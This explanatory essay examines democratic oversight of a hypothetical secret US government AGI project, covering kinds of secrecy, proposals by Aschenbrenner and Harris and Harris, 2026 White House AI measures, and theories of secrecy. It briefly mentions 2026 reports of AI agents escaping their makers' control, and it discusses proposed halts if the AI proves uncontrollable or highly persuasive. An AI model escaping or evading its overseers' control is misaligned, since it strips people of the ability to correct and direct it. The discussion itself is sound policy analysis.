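# Democratic Oversight of Secret Government AGI Projects

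## What a secret government AGI project would be

A secret government AGI project is a hypothetical program in which a state uses public money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Classification rules would keep most citizens, and possibly most of their elected representatives, from knowing what the program does or even that it exists. As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any government runs such a program. The idea still circulates, mostly in the United States and mostly through comparisons to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset*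 (Gibbons, 2026) cites both as signs of how common nuclear analogies have become in official talk. The managers of the original Manhattan Project hid it from nearly all of Congress, so the comparison raises questions about democratic control as well as engineering.

### AGI, superintelligence and model weights

Researchers disagree on the threshold for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with the kinds of test batteries that psychologists use on people, and a score of 100% counts as AGI. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate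 at least $100 billion in profits. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the well-educated-adult definition does not specify whether performing well in response to prompts is enough.

A law that requires approval before an agency builds "AGI" is only as strict as its definition of the term. In a classified program, the people building the system would also decide whether it met that definition.

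Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best human experts in every field, but US agencies must now use a similar term for AI in general. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order requiring them to write "super intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in their letters, reports and websites, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that the order gives the new term the meaning that US law already gave to AI. A federal budget line for "super intelligence" may therefore pay for a chatbot, and is not evidence that anyone is building AI that surpasses experts.

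Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. According to the research institute RAND (2024), reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model of that generation would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief would also be free of any restrictions and monitoring the developer had imposed.

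### The parts of a classified megaproject

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sketches what might follow if the US government took direct control of AGI development. A single project, under or directed by a government, would do all frontier AI training (the training of the most advanced models) in a country or alliance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls this a "US National Project" and allows for versions in which the government is less involved.

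A centralized project need not be secret, and centralization makes secrecy harder. A government that took over all frontier training would find it very hard to hide this, because the leading companies would stop announcing new models. A very secret project would more plausibly run alongside the private laboratories, buying from them and perhaps borrowing their staff.

Whatever its relation to the companies, the project would need public money for chips, buildings and electricity, and a legal way to obtain them. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and control how scarce materials and services are distributed. The executive could in effect stop frontier training elsewhere by claiming enough of the country's computing power, without nationalizing any company. Whether this would work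 is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. If it did, a president could begin a very large project under a statute that Congress passed for other reasons.

The project would also have a secure site and people cleared to enter it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) lists the measures required to keep training methods from the most capable foreign intelligence services, including isolated facilities shielded against stray electronic signals, government-standard vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. The organizing principle is compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the information their task requires. For example, an engineer who tunes the network between chips might never learn what the model can do.

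Compartments also make inspection harder. If only a few people at the top know the whole project, a legislator who questions anyone below them will learn about only part of it, even if the answers are truthful. Using contractors adds to the difficulty, because most AI expertise is in private companies, whose employees answer to their managers before any public body.

In Hastings-Woodhouse's sketch of the chain of command, technical teams report dangerous capabilities to a board and to named officials in the executive branch. An internal audit team and a separate risk-monitoring team receive the same reports. An act of Congress would give the board its power to approve or block major steps, such as training a new model. Without that act, all of these bodies would answer only to the president.

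### Authorization, oversight and accountability

Splitting democratic control by time is more useful than treating it as a single thing that a program either has or lacks, as people often do when they argue about secret programs.

*Public authorization* comes before the work, when elected representatives decide to start and fund a project in a way that citizens can know about and contest. A legislature, auditor or court has *oversight* if, while the work is under way, it has the continuing power to learn what the project does and to change or stop it. A senator who is briefed on a project but can do nothing about it does not have oversight. *Accountability* comes afterwards, when the people who made the decisions have to explain them and can lose office, money or liberty over them.

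A program can have any of these without the others. Congress might vote openly for an AGI project and then never review it. A president might start one under old legal authority and let a few well-staffed legislators inspect it closely, giving it oversight without public authorization. Or outsiders might learn nothing about a project until a commission of inquiry investigated it ten years later.

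Accountability after the fact is less useful for AGI than for most programs. An inquiry can end careers and change the law, but it can't undo a permanent decision. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that losing control of AI systems more powerful than ourselves would be irreversible and probably catastrophic. If that is right, accountability cannot replace the two earlier kinds of control. Someone who expects AGI to arrive gradually, with errors that people can correct, has less reason to worry about late disclosure.

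### Deep and shallow secrecy

A secret is shallow when the public knows that a program exists but not its details. It is deep when the public, and perhaps most legislators, do not know that there is a secret. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew this distinction in 1988 for private dealings such as contracts, and *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) adapted it to governments.

Pozen's main change was to treat a secret's depth as a matter of degree. Depth depends on how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. A program that the executive reveals to the other branches of government but not to the public falls somewhere in the middle.

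The depth of a secret depends on the variety of people who know it as well as their number. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only intelligence officers and a few White House officials know, they all have similar training and loyalties. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers, whose main job is to enforce the law, also know, the plot may not survive. On this account, an AGI project whose fifty insiders included budget examiners and lawyers from other departments would be a shallower secret than one known only to fifty of its own engineers.

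Disclosure helps outsiders most while they can still influence the plan. If the public learns of an assassination plot only the morning after the killing, Pozen would still call the plot a deep secret.

It is hard to define what "the secret" is. Americans in 1943 expected their government to be developing weapons, but hardly any of them expected an atomic one, so Pozen concludes that the depth of the bomb program's secrecy depends on how one describes the program. The same would be true of AGI. The public knows that the US government funds military AI. An official could accurately say that the public has notice of classified AI work, even if the public had no idea that the work aimed to replace human judgment in every domain. Pozen proposes asking whether what people already know gives them meaningful notice of the particular thing being done. By that standard, general knowledge of military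 AI would give the public little notice of an AGI program.

Outsiders can try to uncover a shallow secret because they know it exists. A US case from 2026 shows how, though it concerns testing rules and not an AGI project. In August the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating AI models, but it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would use them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) noted that the process could affect how companies develop advanced AI. By early September the advocacy group Protect Democracy had filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued federal agencies (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). By September 15 the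 government had released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

That is a modest result, but every step depended on the White House having said that the framework existed. Unredacted's *what is deep secrecy* (2010) tells people who file such requests that it is hard to ask for a record they don't know exists.

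### Hiding a project and protecting what it holds

Security means protecting particular assets, such as model weights, from theft. An AGI project could do this without hiding its existence, just as a bank publishes its address but locks its vault. Weights suit this approach well because they are stored on servers and take up terabytes, and RAND notes that their size makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent.

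Training methods are harder to isolate from a project's daily work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe them as scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and some are compact enough to leak through a brief chat or a glance at a screen. They are also worth stealing, because between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Protecting them means keeping their content secret, which requires restricting what staff may say and to whom. The project's existence can still be public, since an openly acknowledged site could apply all of the strictest measures in the RAND study.

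Hiding the site as well might add some security, since a rival who does not know of a project has no reason to send spies to it. This is the best security argument for deep secrecy, but its strength depends on how long a project with thousands of staff and an enormous electricity demand could escape the notice of a competent intelligence service.

Suppose the US government builds AGI in a program called Larkspur. The program has $60 billion over five years, 4,000 staff with security clearances, and a fenced site on federal land in the desert. The model's weights stay on isolated servers, and staff may not discuss training methods outside their compartments.

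In the *open* version, the government announces Larkspur and its goal. Anyone can look up its cost, its director and the conditions that would make it stop. The weights and methods remain classified.

In the *shallow* version, the government confirms that Larkspur is a classified computing program and declines to say more. Reporters can photograph the power lines and guess that the aim is AGI, but nobody will confirm it.

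In the *deep* version, the public does not know that Larkspur exists. Maps show the site as a storage depot, most of the staff believe they are working on weapons simulation, and about thirty officials know the project's purpose.

All three differ in who can object, but they have the same servers and compartments and are equally hard to steal from once a spy is inside.

### How a legislature controls a program

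A legislature has a few ordinary ways to control the executive. It can pass a *statute* that creates a program, states its purpose and sets limits. It must also fund the program through an *appropriation*, usually every year, so officials have to keep returning to ask for money. The Genesis Mission, an AI program that the US Department of Energy runs openly, is a routine example. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the program's director, Darío Gil, had spent months urging Congress to provide more funding. Congress can refuse such a request, and outsiders can argue for or against it.

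Between votes, committees hold *hearings* where officials answer questions, and *auditors* compare what a program spent and did with what the law allowed. The *press* reports on all this, and *elections* let voters punish or reward it. These controls would apply to Larkspur differently in each version.

| Means of control | Open | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Names the goal and the limits | Authorizes "classified advanced computing" | None; officials rely on older, general powers |
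| Appropriation | A published line that members debate | A figure in a classified annex that members may read in a secure room | Money inside budget lines for other things |
| Hearings | Public, with closed sessions on technical matters | Closed; members may not repeat what they hear | None, or a private briefing for a few leaders |
| Audit | Published findings, plus a classified annex | Cleared auditors report to committees | Inspectors within the executive, if someone tells them |
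| Press and elections | Voters can judge the goal, cost and conduct | Voters can judge the choice to keep the program secret | Nothing to judge until a leak |

Reasonable people will disagree most about the shallow column, where much of the oversight machinery still works and a determined committee could cut Larkspur's budget. But as Pozen observes, Congress exercises its authority largely through public processes, and its rival parties have an incentive to expose each other's mistakes. A member who learns something alarming in a closed room can't use either advantage, because they can't hold a public hearing, explain a vote to constituents or win over colleagues who lack access. The strictest US arrangements, such as special access programs and briefings for only the eight legislators known as the Gang of Eight, give even fewer members access.

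In the deep column, one control remains, though only formally. Congress must still approve the depot's budget line, as it would any other. The spending may therefore be lawful on paper, but members who think they are funding a depot have not authorized an AGI project in any sense a voter would recognize.

### The question and the evidence

The central question is how much control a legislature and the public could keep over a secret AGI project, what they would lose, and whether secrecy would add enough speed or security to justify the loss. Nobody has observed such a project, so all the evidence is indirect. Proposals and government announcements show what officials want and have begun. Political theory can clarify what consent requires, but it can't measure how much time secrecy saves. Strategic models and scenarios can compare a hidden race with an open one, but the results depend heavily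 on their designers' assumptions about rivals. Statutes set out the duties that officials formally owe to Congress.

Evidence of what officials do in practice has to come from history, above all from secret nuclear programs and the record of intelligence oversight. Evidence of how secrecy affects the work itself comes from studies of what happens to research when a government classifies it. Large projects that legislatures authorized in the open provide a comparison. The historical record is biased because it contains only the secrets that came out, and more archival work can't remove that bias.

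## What has been proposed and what the US government has set up

Three documents published within a year of each other predicted or proposed an American government AGI project. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. In one of them, *IV. The Project*, he predicts that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI the top recommendation of 32, MeriTalk reported. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) contains the most detailed plan. Harris and Harris work at Gladstone AI, which advises on AI and national security, and they spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence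 officers and constitutional lawyers.

In its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, also urged the incoming administration to organize "moonshot" programs modeled on the Manhattan Project.

A forecast, a short recommendation and a 62-page study can't fairly be expected to give equal detail, but a legislator reading any of them would want to know who would build and pay for the project, what it would keep secret and from whom, and who could stop it.

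### Who would build it and who would pay

None of the authors wants civil servants to build AGI. Aschenbrenner expects the government to deal with the AI companies roughly as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The companies would agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay trillions for chips and electricity. He concedes that this arrangement would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since no company may possess a finished nuclear weapon.

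Harris and Harris asked officials in dozens of departments and agencies who should own such a project, and concluded that the Department of Energy, the home of the Genesis Mission, would probably have to. But most of the specialists they interviewed, including some inside the government, doubted that a department could run frontier AI development day to day. They would therefore limit the government to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control over the AI and the chain of command. Companies would do the rest in a public-private partnership.

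Cost is another reason Harris and Harris favor this approach. The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, which Harris and Harris put at almost a fifth of all federal discretionary spending. The two would let private investors keep paying for AI capabilities and earn returns on any models the project could sell safely. The government would pay for security, AI control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

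Harris and Harris say that any major government funding would need Congress's support, but this division of costs would give Congress less control than it has over an ordinary agency. If investors pay for the training and taxpayers pay for the guards and inspectors, refusing to fund the project would remove the guards and inspectors, but the training could continue.

The Commission wanted Congress to establish and fund the program and to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also asked Congress to direct the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, DX, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before any others. The Commission stressed partnership with private companies but offered no specific investment strategy.

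Long contracts weaken Congress's yearly control over a program's budget. Harris and Harris go further and ask for "no-year" money, which does not expire at the end of the fiscal year. They admit that Congress gives up some of its power by granting it. But they argue that a project in a close race could not withstand a spending freeze every autumn, when Congress fails to pass a budget on time and funds agencies through stopgap measures. Funding with a fixed term of two or three years would address much of that concern and still require officials to return to Congress for more.

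### What would be secret, and from whom

Aschenbrenner argues at length for security because he thinks Chinese intelligence will make stealing model weights its top priority, and that no private company could defend against this alone. He therefore expects researchers to face extreme vetting and constant monitoring, work in rooms built for classified information, and have less freedom to quit, though none of these measures requires hiding the project.

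He says much less about hiding the project itself. In the main text he writes that Congress will "likely" have to be involved, both because of the cost and for checks and balances. A footnote adds that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, that "we probably shouldn't repeat that here", and that key officials should perhaps need Senate confirmation. He does not propose deep secrecy, but his model for an alliance of democracies is the Quebec Agreement, which he describes as a secret pact between Churchill and Roosevelt, and which therefore gave their legislatures no say.

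A critic can fairly object that Aschenbrenner assumes a closed project without arguing for one. He never explains why the public should not know, for example, the project's budget or the conditions under which it would stop. His best reply is that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". On this view, governments classify technologies that they expect to decide wars, regardless of what essayists prefer, so people who care about the outcome should work on making the project competent and starting it early. This answers the charge that he is campaigning for secrecy, but he also calls The Project the only sane option available, and to defend that claim he would need to compare a closed government project with an open one.

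Harris and Harris conclude that trying to conceal the project would fail. Everyone they asked, from intelligence officers to energy experts, agreed that its electricity use would reveal it to foreign governments. Spreading the computers over several states would not help, because the links between sites would be too easy to attack. They expect China to know about the project from the start and to speed up its own work in response.

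The claim that rivals would detect the project rests on anonymous interviews that outsiders cannot check, but it is plausible because the data center envisioned would draw about a gigawatt. If the claim is right, a government that hid the project's existence would be hiding it mainly from its own citizens. Spotting a large data center is easier than learning what runs inside it, so a rival might know about the site for some time without knowing its purpose.

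Harris and Harris still want much about the project kept secret. They favor remote sites partly because municipal records and freedom of information requests could reveal security-sensitive details. They also hold that no version of the project can succeed without offensive operations against rival AI programs from the first day. The redacted edition of their report blacks out passages on how the United States would delay China's progress and on the "denial capabilities" the project would develop. The public can therefore read the case for the project without being able to evaluate the parts most likely to provoke a conflict.

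The Commission did not specify what should be secret. The Washington Times (2024) noted that the Commission's model, the Manhattan Project, was a secret wartime crash program, but the Commission asked Congress to create the new program by legislation. Its members probably had the Manhattan Project's speed and scale in mind, though a president who wanted to could read the comparison more literally.

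All three documents cite a race with China to justify moving quickly with less scrutiny. The Obsolete Newsletter objected that the Commission was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". Harris and Harris later pointed to a Chinese commitment of one trillion yuan to AI infrastructure, about $275 billion after adjusting for Chinese prices, and to reports that DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports. This is evidence that China takes AI seriously and guards its secrets, but weaker evidence that it has a project to build superintelligence, which the case for racing to build an American one depends on.

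### Who would be in command

Aschenbrenner's most important argument for a government project is that a private company should not control superintelligence, which he expects to be, at least at first, the most powerful military weapon in existence. Democracies long ago decided that elected governments should control the military. If a company built superintelligence, he argues, its chief executive would control that weapon and might be able to overthrow the government. The executive would not need the staff's cooperation, because AI would already have replaced most of them.

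The government could abuse the weapon too. Aschenbrenner answers that the US military could already seize power, but is held back by laws, courts and habits, such as generals refusing illegal orders, that have survived centuries of use. He trusts the constitution more than the special governance arrangements of AI companies, which he writes "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is apparently referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within days.

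Aschenbrenner's comparison is persuasive, but its conclusion depends on two conditions. The first is that the project informs courts and legislatures, since the argument favors a government project only as far as they know enough to check it. His footnote about Congress is therefore essential to his case, although he presents it as an aside. The second is that humans still carry out the orders. Aschenbrenner worries that a chief executive with an automated staff would face no resistance from employees, but a president with an automated project would likewise face none from generals.

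Harris and Harris acknowledge this second difficulty, writing that the checks and balances of American democracy "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence", whoever owns it, and that a political appointee who happened to oversee the project could end up with more power than any leader in history. They propose building new checks before the project needs them, modeled on the command system for nuclear weapons, in which officials settle in advance which decisions a local commander may make quickly and which must go higher. They say the comparison is imperfect because a nuclear crew has few choices, mainly where to aim and whether to launch, while an AI system accepts almost any instruction, so somebody would have to check the instructions themselves.

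Some of their suggestions are concrete enough for a committee to adopt. Overseers would talk directly and constantly to the project's researchers, because interviewees on both sides complained that AI companies use their policy staff to filter what officials hear. Researchers would have whistleblower protection and a duty to report problems. Nobody would be allowed to question an AI system alone if tests showed it to be highly persuasive. The project would have to be able to halt if there was a serious security breach, if there was evidence that people could not control the AI, or if oversight seemed about to fail.

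They do not settle who would order the halt or how many people would have to agree to a major decision. They also accept that the controlling group must stay small for security, which makes nearly everything else on the list harder to achieve.

They counter with an argument for openness based on the national interest. If other countries have to choose sides in a race, they argue, the United States can attract them by publicly committing to democratic oversight, a promise that China could not credibly match. The United States would have this advantage only if it had acknowledged the project.

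| | Aschenbrenner | The Commission | Harris and Harris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds | Merged or contracted AI companies, with a core team at a secure site | AI, cloud and data center companies under federal contract | A public-private partnership, probably under the Department of Energy |
| Who pays | Congress, in the trillions | Congress, through multiyear contracts | Investors for capabilities; government for security, control and oversight |
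| What is secret | Weights, methods and much of the daily work | Not specified | Sensitive details and operations; they think hiding the project from China is impossible |
| Who knows | Congress, "likely"; the Senate might confirm key officials | Congress authorizes the program; later reporting not specified | Elected representatives, and overseers with direct access to researchers |
| Who can stop it | The government's chain of command | Not specified | Conditions for a halt, but no named decision-maker |

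### How Aschenbrenner's forecast has fared

Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2025 or 2026 AI would bring large technology companies more than $100 billion a year and outperform people with doctorates at raw problem-solving. He expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, The Project to begin between late 2026 and 2028, and superintelligence to arrive by 2030.

Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that, by May 21, 2026, most of Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true, gained support or were on course. His political predictions had mostly not come about. The companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition. The administration had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project, and it had loosened export controls. No public evidence of The Project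 had appeared by early December, though Aschenbrenner's deadline leaves another two years.

Aschenbrenner thought that "genuinely terrifying demonstrations" of AI, such as a system hacking critical infrastructure by itself, would persuade officials that they needed a Manhattan Project. Reports in 2026 of AI agents escaping their makers' control caused that kind of alarm, but the government has so far asked for voluntary restraint instead of taking over AI development. In September, President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Aschenbrenner can reply that he predicted a slow start followed by a sudden change, as with Covid in March 2020. Events so far are consistent with that prediction, and it can't be ruled out until 2028.

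### What the government has set up so far

The US government's publicly known AI measures of 2026 deal with coordination, procurement and testing. None is an AGI project, but they show how the executive branch handles information about advanced AI when no statute specifies what it must disclose.

In August the White House finished a voluntary testing framework but declined to publish it. The framework was not classified, but its benchmarks and thresholds were. Constantin reported that it would give the government a 30-day preview of frontier models, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The companies under evaluation could therefore comment on rules that voters could not read, and the public could not tell whether any committee of Congress had seen those rules.

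*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials were working with companies that month on confidential safety measures. Members of Congress attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", while the companies proposed ways to keep receiving federal contracts.

On September 29 Trump met the heads of AI companies at the White House, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan built on independent audits and strong internal controls, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) adds oversight by company boards. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according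 to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The commitment is a moral obligation that courts cannot enforce, and Congress did not write it. As of early November the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force," led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will coordinate federal AI policy and consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other members named in the article are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. The group reports to the president and the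 White House chief of staff.

Clayton's appointment shows the limits of Aschenbrenner's idea about Senate confirmation. The task force formally exceeds Aschenbrenner's standard, since the Senate had already confirmed Clayton by 51 votes to 47, The Record reported, and the other named members also hold posts that require confirmation. But senators confirmed Clayton to run the intelligence agencies before the task force existed, so they had no occasion to ask how he would lead national AI policy. Confirmation would give the Senate some control over an AGI project only if the law made leading that project a separate post.

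The chief of staff does not need Senate confirmation. Susie Wiles, who held the job when Trump created the task force, had been the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. The article calls her the "then" chief of staff and describes the gap left by staff upheavals. When one adviser coordinates policy informally, a committee has no fixed office to question after that adviser leaves.

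The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluates advanced AI models. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason. On November 8 ABC News carried a report, citing two anonymous former officials, that the White House had asked the center's officials to answer informally to one of its offices.

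Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress the center's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent director. One director served for only days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months.

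The center has also stopped publishing its research. In August, Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing. In November, the White House did not answer specific questions about the center and pointed instead to the new task force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from outside advisers. If a president started an AGI project, this center would be an obvious civilian body to test the project's systems, but its staff would already be reporting informally to the White House directing the project.

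## Can a public authorize what it is not told?

Harris and Harris want elected representatives to back an AGI project whose sensitive details stay secret. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to be involved but does not say how much voters would learn. Both assume that people can authorize a project without knowing most of what it does. Philosophers have debated that assumption since the eighteenth century, mostly in discussions of diplomacy, police work and nuclear weapons.

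### The publicity principle

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if those who take it could not announce the principle behind it without defeating their own purpose. For example, a large state that intends to annex any small neighbor whose land divides its territory can't say so, because the small states would unite against it. Kant took this need for silence as a sign of injustice.

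The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that the publicity test is a thought experiment, so officials can pass it without publishing anything. A principle can also pass the test and still be unjust. For example, a ruler too powerful to resist can announce harsh plans and lose nothing. The test therefore restrains the strongest governments least, which limits its use for a project that might make one government too powerful to resist.

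A bigger difficulty is how broadly to state the principle. If police announce the date of a raid on the mafia, the suspects will leave, but that does not make the raid unjust. Testing a more general principle, such as "police may keep the dates of raids secret", avoids this problem because police can announce it without ruining the raids. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no rule for how general the principle should be. The same project could fail the test if described as "we will build AGI at a hidden site in the desert" and pass if described as "the government may conceal some defense programs".

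Jeremy Bentham judged secrecy by its effects. In *On Publicity*, he called it "an instrument of conspiracy" that should not be the system of a regular government. He still favored secret ballots where open voting would expose voters to pressure from interests opposed to the public's. In a footnote in *The Principles of International Law*, he put the burden of proof on those who want secrecy, who must at least describe a case in which openness would cause a specific harm. By that standard, officials who want to hide an AGI project's budget would have to show what harm publishing the budget would do, and the danger of publishing the project's model weights would not be enough.

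### Thompson's dilemma

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the problem its modern form in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Some policies that citizens might well support "could not be carried out as effectively or at all" if officials made them public. But citizens can't authorize a policy they don't know about, or hold anyone to account for it. Officials must therefore give up either the policy or the public's approval of it.

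Thompson proposes asking citizens to approve the rules about secrecy instead of the secrets. Officials would admit that they are keeping something secret, give their reasons in general terms and publish the procedure they use to decide. Thompson calls this "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy". For example, voters who know the government's anti-terrorism policy and its rules for classifying intelligence can support or oppose the secrecy without reading the files.

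He concedes that people who judge a policy in general terms often miss what is controversial about a particular use of it. A voter might approve of classified research on advanced AI but be appalled to learn that the project was sabotaging foreign laboratories, or that its directors had accepted a one-in-ten chance of losing control of the system.

Thompson's solution does not cover a project whose existence is hidden, because it requires officials to admit that there is a secret. US agencies sometimes give a "Glomar response", refusing to confirm or deny that a document exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that citizens could accept a public rule allowing such responses, as long as they can debate the permitted grounds and there are checks on how officials use the responses. By analogy, a defender of deep secrecy could propose that Congress openly pass a still more general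 rule, letting the president start certain programs without ever confirming that they exist.

This law's wording would determine how much say it gave voters. If it mentioned only "defense programs", a voter picturing a new spy plane would not have what Pozen calls meaningful notice that it covered AGI. If it named AGI, the public would know that such a project might exist and could ask candidates about it, which would make the secret shallower. A public can therefore agree to let officials hide a project's existence only if it knows what kind of project they may hide. Even then, it would have authorized officials only to start such a project, and outsiders would struggle to question how they used that power.

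Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, defended deep secrecy more consistently. He argued that secrecy can sometimes make an action right that would otherwise be wrong, and that officials and other enlightened people should keep this opinion itself fairly secret. A government that followed Sidgwick might do good, but it could not claim that the public had agreed.

### Mokrosinska's defense of state secrecy

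Dorota Mokrosinska, a philosopher at Leiden University, thinks citizens can authorize secret policies without the extra publicity that Thompson asks for. *Why states have no right to privacy* (2018) starts from the old idea that a law binds people because of who made it and how, not because each of them has read it and judged it good. People who disagree about justice still need a single set of rules, so they accept a procedure for choosing one. Mokrosinska argues that if a decision's authority does not come from its content, citizens don't need to know the content to authorize it. They authorize a power to decide within limits, which can include a power to decide some things in secret.

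Officials still have to answer for what they do. A stockbroker who ruins a client can't refuse to explain her trades by calling them private. Similarly, Mokrosinska argues, a government has no right to privacy against its citizens, only a right to secrecy that they gave it and can take back.

Her defense therefore covers only shallow secrets, since nobody can demand an account of a program they have never heard of. She also has a more technical objection to deep secrecy. By classifying information, a government tells citizens not to seek it. If the classification is itself secret, citizens never receive this instruction, so it can't guide them and has no authority over them. She concludes that the Manhattan Project lacked democratic authority.

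Gabriel Schoenfeld disagrees in *Necessary Secrets* (2010). He calls self-preservation "the most fundamental business of democratic governance" and defends the bomb project's secrecy as necessary to it. Mokrosinska answers that a good purpose does not make the means democratic, just as breaking into a car to take an accident victim to hospital is still breaking into a car. In 2018 she allowed that deep secrecy might still be justified.

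By *Necessary but Illegitimate* (2022), Mokrosinska would grant at most "vindication", a weaker term than she had used before. It means that the political community looks back on a wrongful act and, all things considered, does not regret it. She argues that necessity can't work as a rule because officials can cite each new threat as a reason to lower the threshold for secrecy. When the British government used a veto meant for "exceptional circumstances" to block the release of Cabinet minutes on the Iraq war, the country's Information Commissioner observed that the most significant Cabinet discussions would always count as exceptional. Mokrosinska repeated the argument in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), on the Blog of the APA.

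Her defense is weakest on enforcement. Secret policies have authority only if they respect limits such as equality, self-government and the rule of law, and voters can't check whether a classified program does. She relies on oversight committees to check, but admits that they usually depend on the agencies for information and work in secret themselves. She suggests, among other remedies, stronger powers to demand evidence and a system like Germany's, in which majority and opposition parties take turns chairing the intelligence oversight committee.

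### Sagar's case for leaks

The political theorist Rahul Sagar, in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), doubts that such remedies can work. Lawmakers and judges are supposed to check the executive, but they lack the relevant information and can't tell how much harm a disclosure would do. Giving a few legislators full access would let them know enough to judge, but Sagar writes that "their own conduct as overseers is shielded from public view" (quoted in the *Claremont Review of Books*). The public then can't tell whether those legislators are still independent.

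The remaining option is for officials to leak. Sagar thinks leaks can be an "effective and credible" check on the executive, but he would keep them illegal because no single official can be certain which disclosures will serve the public interest. He would excuse a leaker only under strict conditions. Memex's *When are leaks legitimate?* lists five, the first of which concerns real wrongdoing.

Critics see dangers in relying on leakers. Appleby (2014), in *Grey zone*, asks how to protect whistleblowers without creating "an accountability vacuum", since nobody elected them either. Manosevitz, in *Secrets and Leaks*, a review in the CIA's journal, says that unauthorized disclosures, like abuse, damage the security that secrecy is meant to provide. Mokrosinska's proposals also suggest that Sagar gives up on committees too early. An opposition party that hopes to win the next election has a reason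 to look for abuses even in closed session, although Sagar replies that it may pursue its own agenda instead.

Leaks would be a particularly poor check on an AGI project. Compartmentalization would keep most of the staff from knowing what they were helping to build. If AI took over the research, as Aschenbrenner expects, fewer people would be left to object. A project could also be reckless but lawful, and then a worried engineer might have no wrongdoing to reveal.

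### Rule by experts and weapons that bypass consent

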